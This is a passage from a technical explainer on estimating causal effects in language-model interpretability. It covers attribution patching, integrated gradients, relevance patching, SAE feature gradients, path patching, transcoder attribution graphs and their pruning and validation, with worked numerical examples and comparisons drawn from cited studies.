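The true effect is $m(3) - m(0.5) = 2 - 0 = 2$. The function is flat at $a = 0.5$, so its gradient is 0 and attribution patching estimates the effect as $0 \times 2.5 = 0$. The feature has to pass a threshold before it matters, and the gradient at the starting point contains no information about what happens beyond that threshold. When patching in the other direction, from 3 to 0.5, attribution patching overestimates the size of the effect. The gradient at 3 is 1, so the estimate is $-2.5$, while the true effect is $-2$.

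SAE features seem likely to cause this kind of error, since many of them jump from zero to a large value. But a single feature usually makes up a small part of the whole activation vector, so even a large jump in the feature may change the input to later layers only slightly.

### Averaging gradients along the path

Integrated gradients deals with the threshold by evaluating the gradient at several points between the two values. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average slope over the whole path, times the distance, is the exact change:

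$$m(a_{\text{patch}}) - m(a_{\text{clean}}) = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\, d\alpha .$$

Marks and colleagues approximate the integral with $N = 10$ equally spaced points:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N} \left( \sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}} \right) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \alpha \in \left\{0, \tfrac{1}{10}, \dots, \tfrac{9}{10}\right\}.$$

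The formula in the 2024 preprint omits the factor $1/N$, which the version published in 2025 includes. The preprint's formula therefore gives effects ten times too large. This doesn't change the ranking of the features, but far more of them would pass a fixed cut-off for inclusion in the circuit.

In the threshold example, the ten points are 3, 2.75, 2.5, 2.25, 2, 1.75, 1.5, 1.25, 1 and 0.75. The gradient is 1 at the first eight points and 0 at the last. At $a = 1$ the function has a corner and no unique slope, and software conventionally uses 0. The average gradient is therefore $8/10$, and $0.8 \times 2.5 = 2$, which is the exact effect.

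The exact match is partly luck. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten points, including the clean end of the path but not the patch end. In the example, those points run from 2.75 down to 0.5, seven of them have gradient 1, and the estimate has size 1.75. With ten points, each sharp corner on the path can shift the estimate by about a tenth of the distance times the change in slope, but the result is still far better than an estimate of 0.

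The improvement takes more computation. Marks and colleagues explain that they can process many nodes together if none depends on another, but not two nodes where one feeds into the other. Moving the earlier node changes the later one, taking it off its own path from clean to patch value. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of points and the number of successive stages in the model. In Pythia-70M, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel, so the 19 dictionaries form 13 stages, one for the embeddings and two for each of the six layers. With ten points per stage, each pair needs 130 backward passes, compared with one for attribution patching.

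Processing a whole dictionary together also slightly changes what the method measures, because all the features move along their paths at once. Suppose $m = a \cdot b$ and the patch moves both $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone has an indirect effect of zero, because the other is still 0. Patching both raises $m$ by 1. If both move together, the gradient for $a$ at each point is the current value of $b$, which averages $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so integrated gradients assigns $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to each. This is a reasonable way to divide a joint effect, and it could find features that one-at-a-time patching misses. But a difference between integrated gradients and exact patching is therefore not always a numerical error.

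### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, takes as much computation as attribution patching but changes the gradient. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) adapted it in *RelP* from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that explains a network's output by distributing it backwards, layer by layer, over the parts that produced it. The rules for doing this are intended to keep the total the same at every layer. Arora and colleagues developed the same technique at about the same time.

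The RelP score is again the activation difference times a gradient, but the gradient comes from a modified backward pass that treats part of each nonlinear operation as a constant. The forward pass is unchanged, so every activation and the metric keep their true values.

| Operation | What it computes | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | the vector, centred in some models, divided by a measure of its size | the divisor is a constant |
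| GELU or SiLU activation function | $x \cdot \Phi(x)$ or $x \cdot \sigma(x)$ | the second factor is a constant |
| Attention | a weighted sum of information from earlier positions | the attention weights are constants |
| Gate in an MLP | a product $x \cdot g(x)$ | the gradient is halved |

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and both rise smoothly from 0 to 1. Halving the gradient at a gate prevents double counting. For a product $uv$, multiplying either factor by its gradient gives $uv$, so without halving, the two contributions would add up to twice the output.

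Normalisation is the clearest example of why freezing can help. Suppose a model divides a vector by its length and the metric is the first coordinate of the result. Replacing $\mathbf{x}_{\text{clean}} = (1, 0)$ with $\mathbf{x}_{\text{patch}} = (0, 1)$ lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is $-1$. The ordinary gradient at $(1, 0)$ is zero in both directions, because lengthening the vector doesn't change the result and a tiny sideways step hardly changes its first coordinate. Attribution patching therefore estimates an effect of 0. RelP treats the length as a constant, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the estimate is $(-1, 1) \cdot (1, 0) = -1$, which matches the true effect.

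RelP succeeds here because the two vectors have the same length. If $\mathbf{x}_{\text{patch}}$ were $(2, 0)$, the true effect would be 0, but RelP would give $+1$. An activation usually has about the same length on two similar prompts, so the equal-length case is more relevant for paired prompts.

RelP improves less on attribution patching for activation functions. In the ReLU example, it gives 0, like attribution patching, because ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1, and RelP freezes that factor at the clean value, where it is 0. With GELU instead of ReLU, the true effect is about 2.11, while attribution patching gives 0.33 and RelP gives 0.77. RelP is closer, but it still uses only the clean end of the path.

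Freezing the attention weights also has a drawback, because RelP then misses any effect a feature has on the output by changing where a head attends. In the indirect-object task, for example, it misses how some features steer attention away from the repeated name.

Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models, from Pythia-70M to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did much better on the residual stream, but its gains on attention outputs were smaller. They suggest that attention may need more careful rules.

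These correlations are for whole components, such as a full MLP output at one position, not single SAE features. Patching a whole component changes the activation much more than patching one feature does, so attribution patching may be less accurate for components than for features. Correlation also ignores scale. If every estimate were half the exact effect, the correlation would still be 1, but a fixed cut-off would reject many features that belong in the circuit.

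The evidence for SAE features is indirect. Jafari and colleagues built subject-verb agreement circuits in Pythia-70M from RelP scores, and these preserved the model's performance about as well as circuits from ten-point integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues found that RelP improved slightly on integrated gradients for SAEs on MLP outputs in Llama 3.1 8B, but not for SAEs on the residual stream. RelP helped more with neurons, where it led to smaller circuits. Neither comparison tests whether individual feature scores are right, because a circuit can perform well with many wrong scores as long as the right features rank near the top.

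RelP also needs suitable rules for each architecture, whereas attribution patching works on any model through which software can compute gradients.

### Getting the gradient of a feature

SAE features aren't part of the original language model, so its backward pass doesn't compute their gradients. Marks and colleagues add them to the computation by running the SAE during the forward pass and replacing the activation $\mathbf{x}$ with the sum of its weighted features, the constant offset and the error. That sum equals $\mathbf{x}$, so the model's output doesn't change. Because the activation is now computed from the $f_i$ and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, the backward pass can compute the gradient of the metric with respect to each of them.

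This only works with two corrections. The obvious way to compute the error is $\boldsymbol{\epsilon} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. If $\mathbf{x}^u$ is the activation before the replacement (upstream) and $\mathbf{x}^d$ the activation after it (downstream), then

$$\mathbf{x}^d = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (\mathbf{x}^u - \hat{\mathbf{x}}).$$

Raising $f_i$ by 0.1 adds $0.1\,\mathbf{v}_i$ to $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and takes the same amount off the error. The two cancel, and the software correctly reports that $f_i$ has no effect on $\mathbf{x}^d$. Every feature would get a gradient of exactly zero. The experimenter wants to change the feature while the error keeps its clean value, as in step 5 of exact patching. A *stop-gradient* does this by telling the software to treat the error as a constant:

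$$\mathbf{x}^d = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathrm{stopgrad}(\mathbf{x}^u - \hat{\mathbf{x}}).$$

The feature gradients are now correct, but the gradients for earlier layers are wrong. Everything upstream affects $\mathbf{x}^d$ through $\mathbf{x}^u$. With the error term held constant, gradients can pass only through the SAE's encoder, so the computed gradients omit any information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The estimated effect would be too small for an early feature that acts largely through a later layer's error term. These losses could compound across 19 dictionaries in a row.

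The second correction is a *pass-through gradient*. When the backward pass reaches the SAE, the software copies the gradient from the downstream side straight to the upstream side:

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}^u} m \leftarrow \nabla_{\mathbf{x}^d} m .$$

This is right because $\mathbf{x}^d$ and $\mathbf{x}^u$ are equal, so any change upstream appears in full downstream. Earlier nodes then receive the gradients they would have had without the SAE.

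There is a simpler way that avoids both corrections, which Marks and colleagues describe but do not use. Raising $f_i$ by a small amount moves $\mathbf{x}$ by that amount along $\mathbf{v}_i$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} = \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m .$$

The error is added to the activation directly, so its gradient is the same as the activation's.

A researcher can run the model without an SAE, save $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m$ at each site, and take its dot product with every feature direction afterwards. In Pythia-70M, this means storing 512 numbers per site and position instead of 32,768.

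In the shortcut's estimate, the encoder determines how far each activation moves between the two inputs, and the feature's direction determines the gradient. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that an encoder with a sudden jump, such as the JumpReLU encoders of the public Gemma 2 SAEs, therefore doesn't cause problems for the gradient.

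It provides a useful test for bugs as well. The constant offset is the same on both inputs, so

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{patch}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{clean}} = \sum_i (f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}})\,\mathbf{v}_i + (\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{\text{patch}} - \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{\text{clean}}).$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m$ shows that the attribution-patching scores of all the features at a site, plus the score of the error node, must add up to the score of the whole activation vector. If they don't, the code has a mistake. This check can't detect a poor Taylor approximation, because that would affect both sides equally.

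### Where the estimates fail

Marks and colleagues checked their estimates on 30 inputs with agreement across a relative clause. They compared the estimated effects of individual features and error nodes at single token positions with the exact effects measured by patching. Attribution patching was accurate for most of Pythia-70M, but it underestimated the effects of nodes in the layer-0 MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was considerably more accurate for these nodes, so Marks and colleagues used it for their circuits.

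Early nodes are the hardest case for gradient-based estimates because their influence passes through every later nonlinearity, whereas the influence of a last-layer feature passes through only the final normalisation and the unembedding. Jafari and colleagues, citing Neel Nanda's earlier work on whole components, add that the residual stream has large activations, and that normalisation makes the response to large changes far from linear. They also point out that the first MLP in GPT-2 small acts as an extension of the embedding. Patching it can therefore amount to replacing the word, and a gradient computed at one word poorly predicts the effect of swapping it for another.

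Underestimating the effects of early features can make the circuit seem to begin in the middle layers. If a researcher applies one cut-off to the whole model, the early features that detect the subject's number are the first to fall below it. A reader could then mistake the circuit's late start for a fact about the model.

Exact patching is feasible for the features in the circuit. For 100 features and 30 pairs, it takes 3,000 runs, plus those that store the activations. But this only catches features whose estimates are too high. A feature like the one in the threshold example, with an estimate of 0 and a true effect of 2, never enters the circuit, so it is never checked. The sample of features to check should therefore include some with low scores from every layer and type of site, especially those whose activations differ greatly between the two inputs. It also helps to compare the sizes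 and signs of the estimated and exact effects as well as their correlation, and to report the early layers separately, since good agreement in the later layers can hide poor agreement in the early ones.

Accuracy on this task does not guarantee accuracy on other tasks or in deeper models. The 30 inputs all come from one sentence template, and the model has six layers. A deeper model has many more nonlinear steps between an early feature and the output.

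### Choosing features by their activations instead

Some researchers look for features whose activations are associated with the behaviour, without using gradients. They might rank features by the correlation between activation and correct answers, or by the difference in average activation between two groups of prompts. They might also use a linear probe, here a regression that predicts the model's output from a feature's activation. They then ablate the top-ranked features, or steer the model by adding multiples of the features' directions to its activations.

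Guo and colleagues argue that activation statistics can't in general determine what such an intervention will do. Suppose a dataset has only two prompts, with activation vectors $\mathbf{x}_1$ and $\mathbf{x}_2$, and $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction at right angles to the difference between them. The two prompts don't differ along $\mathbf{v}$, so the data can't show how the output responds to movement in that direction. A second model could add $t\,\mathbf{v} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_1)$ to the first model's output, for any nonzero number $t$. This term is zero on both prompts, so every correlation, group difference and probe is the same for the two models, but pushing the activation along $\mathbf{v}$ has a different effect in each. The statistics therefore can't determine the size or sign of the effect.

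With $n$ prompts, the differences between activations span at most $n - 1$ dimensions. Guo and colleagues evaluate features within groups of at most eleven prompts with the same task, answer and length, so the differences within each group span at most ten dimensions out of thousands. The typical steering edit fell almost entirely outside those dimensions.

The argument depends on allowing every such alternative model. A researcher who has the weights knows which model is in front of them and can compute the gradient directly. More varied prompts also cover more dimensions, so the argument is weaker for a large, diverse dataset. Even there, Guo and colleagues show that a probe can give the wrong answer for three other reasons:

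- The output may respond nonlinearly, so the average trend across prompts differs from the model's sensitivity at each one.
- The feature may be correlated with whatever actually affects the output. If two coordinates always have the same value and the model uses only the second, a probe on the first predicts an effect of 1 per unit, while changing the first has no effect.
- In an ablation, the size of the edit varies from prompt to prompt, and it may be largest exactly where the model is most or least sensitive.

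The experiment tested four models, each with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream at one layer. The eleven tasks included country capitals, antonyms, indirect objects and arithmetic. Features were selected on 7,063 prompts, and their effects were measured on 1,755 others. The metric was the log-probability of the answer, rescaled within each task. Features were then set to zero one at a time, and the actual change was compared with two predictions, one from the gradient and one from a probe that reads the feature at the final token position.

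| Model | Gradient predicts the right sign | Probe predicts the right sign | Gradient effect as a share of the probe's, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 3.2% |

The last column comes from a separate comparison for steering along selected features, which included only 23 cases for Llama. By these medians, the effects estimated with the probe were about 20 to 35 times larger than those estimated with the gradient.

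The probe's sign scores of 17–35% are below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, partly because the probe often predicted zero. Guo and colleagues count only ablations with a non-zero effect, so they score a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe predicts zero for any feature that is never active at the final position, even if the feature is important earlier in the prompt. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a negligible effect according to the probe but not the gradient, and almost all of these were never active at the final position. Probes that average over positions avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects overall.

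A feature's rank can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. For example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method for finding important features ranked one feature first and another 23rd. Zeroing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. Zeroing the first barely changed it, even though this altered the activation vector four times as much. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

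Gradients were also better at identifying the features with the largest effects. For each task and model with enough data, Guo and colleagues checked which score ranked the feature with the largest actual steering effect first. The gradient did so in 16 of 28 cases, the statistical method in 3 and the probe coefficient in 1. On new prompts, ablating sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had a larger average effect than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, for every task and model. The gradient sets also had a larger effect than sets chosen by the statistical method used in the Turkish example in three of the four models, but a smaller effect in Gemma 2 2B.

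The experiments also help show how far we can trust a gradient estimate. For small steering steps, the predicted and real effects were almost identical. For steps as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the gradient still had the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that size, the real effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half. Patching uses activations the model produced on real prompts, which keeps it within the range where the sign was reliable. But each SAE in the study covers one layer, so the results do not show whether the estimates are equally good in the early layers, where Marks and colleagues found the largest errors.

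Activation statistics can still produce a list of candidate features with little compute, as Guo and colleagues accept, but researchers must then estimate each candidate's effect with gradients or, preferably, measure it exactly by patching. Even an exact measurement gives the total effect over every path from the feature to the output, so it doesn't show which later features pass the influence on.

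## Measuring connections between features

Researchers have to measure edges to find which later features carry an earlier feature's influence. There are far more edges than nodes, so researchers again rely mostly on estimates.

### Path patching

Path patching changes what one later node receives from an earlier node and leaves the earlier node's other effects alone. Suppose an upstream feature $u$ detects plural subjects and a downstream feature $d$ promotes plural verbs. To measure the edge from $u$ to $d$, the experimenter:

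1. runs the model on the patch input and stores $u$'s activation;
2. runs the model on the clean input with $u$ set to that value, holds every node between $u$ and $d$ at its clean value, and records the activation that $d$ takes;
3. runs the model on the clean input again, with $u$ back at its clean value and $d$ set to the value from step 2, and lets everything after $d$ respond.

The effect of the edge is the change in the metric in step 3. Every other node that reads $u$ still receives the clean value, so the change can only have come through $d$. Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace their indirect-object circuit.

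Node patching can show that $u$ and $d$ both matter, but not whether $u$ acts through $d$. Suppose that patching either one raises the metric by 2. The edge effect is 2 if $u$ acts only through $d$, and 0 if the two lie on separate routes to the output. Patching both nodes together can't reliably distinguish these cases, because a total effect of 2 could also come from separate but redundant routes. Node patching also hides opposing effects. If $u$ raises the metric by 3 through $d$ and lowers it by 2 through another feature, its indirect effect is 1.

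An edge ablation works in the same way, except that it replaces the value passed along the edge with an uninformative one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes an exact version. The researchers stored the vector that each edge transmits, replaced one edge's vector at a time with its average over a batch, and measured how much the model's predicted distribution changed. A separate run for each edge was practical because their nodes were only MLPs and the query, key and value operations of attention.

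Measuring each connection between features separately soon becomes impractical. In Pythia-70M, an average of 108 features are active in the residual stream entering the layer-3 MLP, and 160 in the MLP's output. That gives 17,280 possible edges across one block at one token position.

### Estimating an edge from gradients

Marks and colleagues extend attribution patching to edges by multiplying three quantities:

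$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_{d}\, m\big|_{d_{\text{clean}}} \cdot \nabla_{u}\, d\big|_{u_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

The three factors, from right to left, are the change in the upstream node $u$ between the two inputs, the rate at which the downstream node $d$ responds to $u$, and the rate at which the metric responds to $d$. If $u$ changes by $-2$, $d$ changes by 0.8 per unit of $u$, and the metric changes by 1.5 per unit of $d$, the estimate is $1.5 \times 0.8 \times (-2) = -2.4$.

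This formula is enough for an edge from the residual stream into an attention or MLP block, or from a block back to the residual stream, because no other node lies in between. An edge from one layer's residual stream to the next layer's needs a correction. Part of $u$'s influence goes straight along the stream, and part goes through features in the attention and MLP outputs, which have edges of their own. To avoid counting that influence twice, Marks and colleagues subtract a product of derivatives for each intermediate node $n$:

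$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_{d}\, m \left( \nabla_{u}\, d - \sum_{n} \nabla_{n}\, d \; \nabla_{u}\, n \right) (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

Suppose the example has one intermediate node, which changes by 0.6 per unit of $u$, and $d$ changes by 0.5 per unit of that node's activation. The route through the node accounts for $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ of the total derivative of 0.8. The direct edge therefore gets $1.5 \times (0.8 - 0.3) \times (-2) = -1.5$ instead of $-2.4$. The remaining $-0.9$ comes from the route through the intermediate node.

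When the sum covers every feature and error node in between, what is left is the direct derivative through the residual stream. The stream carries $u$'s direction to the next layer unchanged, so for an active feature $d$ this derivative should equal the dot product of that direction with the weights $d$'s encoder applies to the stream. Comparing the two values is another way to check for bugs.

The subtraction is valid only if no intermediate node feeds into another. This holds in Pythia, where the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel. In a model whose MLP takes the same layer's attention output as input, the sum would twice subtract the effect that passes through both blocks, unless one derivative in each product counted only direct influence.

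Error nodes cause a computational problem. A feature's activation is a single number, but an error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers, and software would normally need a backward pass for each of them to compute $\nabla_u d$. Marks and colleagues avoid this because they need only the product $\nabla_d m \, \nabla_u d$, not the full matrix of derivatives. They compute $\nabla_d m$ in one backward pass, treat it as a constant row vector $\mathbf{g}$, and use

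$$\mathbf{g}\,\nabla_{u}\, d = \nabla_{u}(\mathbf{g} \cdot d).$$

$\mathbf{g} \cdot d$ is a single number, so a second backward pass from it is enough. For example, if $d$ had two coordinates and the metric's gradient were $(2, -1)$, the software would compute $2d_1 - d_2$ and differentiate it. This takes two passes instead of 513, and a similar step handles the subtracted products.

These estimates inherit the weakness of attribution patching, since all the derivatives come from the clean input.

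### Making the edges linear

Replacing the MLPs with transcoders removes one source of nonlinearity between features. The others are the softmax that produces the attention weights and the division in each normalisation step. If a researcher fixes the attention weights and the divisors at their values on a given prompt, the direct influence of one transcoder feature on the input to another is exactly linear.

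In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to apply this idea to an 18-layer research model and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the MLPs with the transcoder and changed nothing else, even their largest one for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. They therefore built a *local replacement model* for each prompt, adding the transcoder's errors back as constants. Its activations and outputs match the original model's exactly, but only on that prompt.

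*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the same procedure in software terms. The researcher applies a stop-gradient to the attention weights and the normalisation divisors. A feature can still influence a later one through the residual stream alone or through attention heads. A head's query-key part determines where it attends, and its output-value part determines what it copies from there. With the attention weights fixed, this copying is multiplication by a matrix.

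The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between the two. Suppose the residual stream contributes 0.4 to this weight, and a head that attends to the source with weight 0.5 contributes $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. With $a_s = 3$, the edge is $3 \times 0.7 = 2.1$. On another prompt the same head might attend with weight 0.1, and the edge would shrink to $3 \times 0.46 = 1.38$.

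All the edges into a feature add up to its *preactivation*, the value compared with a threshold to decide whether the feature is active. An edge of 2.1 therefore adds 2.1 to the next feature's preactivation, and it can be computed from a single prompt. The edges of Marks and colleagues instead measure effects on the metric.

For a cross-layer transcoder, the edge also adds up everything the source writes to the layers before the target, which shortens the graph. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input token to output was 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. In a similar case, the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer graph had them all in layer 1. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph did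 not. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph describes the wrong mechanism.

The part of $w_{s \to t}$ that runs through the residual stream alone is the same on every prompt, but a wiring diagram of the whole model drawn from these weights would include many meaningless edges. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights connect features that were never active together in their sample of about 150 million tokens. This interference arises because millions of features share the same residual stream. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes many of the meaningless edges, but it misses inhibition, because two features are never active together if one always switches the other off.

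### Building and pruning an attribution graph

An attribution graph contains the prompt's token embeddings, its active features, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. For each target node, the software runs one backward pass from the direction the target reads, with all the nonlinear parts fixed. It then takes the dot product of the result with the direction each earlier node writes, which gives every incoming edge. The number of backward passes grows with the number of active features, not the number of pairs, but a short prompt can still produce millions of edges.

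To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their sum. This gives a matrix $A$, whose entry for target $t$ and source $s$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$. Powers of $A$ cover longer paths, so the influence of every node on every other is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Suppose, ignoring embeddings, that an output token receives $+3$ from feature $g$ and $-1$ from feature $f$. Their shares of its input, by absolute value, are 0.75 and 0.25. Feature $g$ receives $+2$ from $f$ and $+2$ from a third feature, $h$, so each supplies half its input. The influence of $g$ on the output is 0.75, that of $f$ is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625$, and that of $h$ is $0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.375$. The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps as many as it can, from the top, without exceeding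 80% of the total. Features $g$ and $f$ together account for 79%, so it keeps both and removes $h$. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that make up 98% of the total.

With these settings, pruning usually removes about nine nodes in ten and leaves roughly one edge in 500. On one prompt that asks for an acronym, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. Ameisen and colleagues' completeness score fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then to 0.58. This score is the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from sources other than error nodes, with pruned nodes counted as errors, so the ideal is 1. Completeness in a circuit test is a different measure, with an ideal value of 0.

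A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only influence that traces back to the input tokens without ending at an error node. On a patent-text prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and per-layer transcoders scored 0.37, although their completeness scores were nearly equal. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that allocating a budget of 360 active features across layers, instead of separately within each layer, raised the average replacement score over 100 prompts from 0.577 to 0.617.

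Neither score is a causal test. The algorithm discards signs, so two routes that contribute $+5$ and $-5$ to the same node both look important, even though they cancel out. A node can therefore have a high influence score but no net effect on the output.

### Checking the graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which could respond to a change differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat edges as hypotheses and test them by intervening in the original model. They often change a group of related features at once, multiplying their activations by $-1$ instead of setting them to zero, and observe how later features and the output change.

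Intervening on a cross-layer feature risks counting its effect twice, because the feature writes to several layers. If the experimenter added the feature's direction at each of them, the change at layer 2 could itself alter layer 3, and the feature's layer-3 contribution would then be added on top. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues compute the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them fixed, while layers after that range respond freely.

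A direct edge is nearly certain to pass the test because the experiment uses the same linear weights as the graph. The informative predictions are about effects further downstream, such as whether the predicted drop in $B$ after suppressing feature $A$ then lowers $C$ and the probability of the output token.

Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. That is good enough for choosing hypotheses to test, but the replacement model is less accurate in layers further from a change. One layer after a change, its response pointed in roughly the same direction as the original model's (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The discrepancies compounded over later layers, and the sizes of the effects became especially unreliable.

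The case studies are also easier to pass than they may look. In several, the experimenters tried different ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They sometimes had to push features well beyond their normal values to change the output, and they kept the original attention weights throughout.

### Explaining where the model attends

As in RelP, fixing the attention weights hides any influence on where a head attends, and in some behaviours the most important step is determining where to attend. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues' graph for such a prompt has edges from "Sally" features to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" instead of another word.

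The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but not to whatever made the model treat 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. The more recent *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating model, also treats attention weights as constants and leaves explaining them to future research.

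A head's attention score between two positions depends on both of them. If $\mathbf{x}_q$ is the vector at the position that attends, $\mathbf{x}_k$ the vector at the position it might attend to, and $M$ the product of the head's query and key matrices, then writing each vector as a sum of features gives

$$\mathbf{x}_q^{\top} M\, \mathbf{x}_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i(\mathbf{x}_q)\, f_j(\mathbf{x}_k)\; \mathbf{v}_i^{\top} M\, \mathbf{v}_j + \text{terms with offsets and errors}.$$

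An attention score depends on pairs of features, one at each position, rather than on single source features. For example, "the current word is Aunt" at one position and "the previous word was Aunt" at the other could together raise the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions. The softmax also depends only on differences between scores. A feature pair that raises every score by 3 leaves the attention unchanged, so a large contribution to one score doesn't by itself explain the attention.

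Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns by interactions between features and add these interactions to attribution graphs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) goes further in a two-layer transformer, replacing both the attention blocks and the MLPs with sparse substitutes. Multiplying features through the query-key matrices and keeping the most important pairs gave a clear graph for the "Aunt Sally" kind of repetition. The paper reports no more interesting behaviour involving transcoder features, which it attributes to the model's limited abilities.

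Another approach, used in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), is to look for a few directions in a head's query-key space that explain which tokens the head attends to. This could reduce the number of feature pairs to examine, but several heads may share one attention computation, so analysing each head separately could be misleading.

### When an intervention changes which features are active

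Attribution graphs include only features that are active on the original prompt, but an intervention can activate others. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens with TopK SAEs. The encoder in a TopK SAE gives every feature a score, keeps the $k$ largest positive scores as activations and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose $k = 2$ and features A, B and C have scores of 5.0, 4.1 and 4.0. The SAE selects A and B. If an earlier intervention lowers B's score by 0.3, to 3.8, C takes its place. B's activation falls from 4.1 to 0 and C's rises from 0 to 4.0. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts that B falls by 0.3 and that C doesn't change. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features and then selects the top two again, which gives the exact activations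 in this case. A feature's margin is how far its score can move before the selection changes, which is 0.1 for both B and C.

Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair on consecutive layers of a Pythia model. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, features that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in activations.

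The table gives each graph's median error after an intervention. The error is the length of the difference between the predicted and true changes, divided by the length of the true change, so predicting no change gives an error of 1.

| SAE pair | Standard graph, feature set to zero | Margin graph, feature set to zero | Standard graph, feature reduced by 10% | Margin graph, feature reduced by 10% |
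|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 1–2 | 0.803 | 0.073 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 3–4 | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4–5 | 0.784 | 0.106 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6–7 | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), layers 3–4, TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), layers 3–4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

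The standard graph's errors for a 10% reduction are small partly because they are medians. Even a reduction this mild changed the selection in 19–25% of cases, and the median doesn't reflect the large errors in those cases.

The ReLU row is relevant to the older circuits because the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained follow the ReLU design. A ReLU feature rises smoothly from zero, so an entering feature starts small instead of jumping to 4.0, and this problem should affect those SAEs much less. JumpReLU features, which Ameisen and colleagues use, do jump at a threshold, but Li's experiments include no JumpReLU pair.

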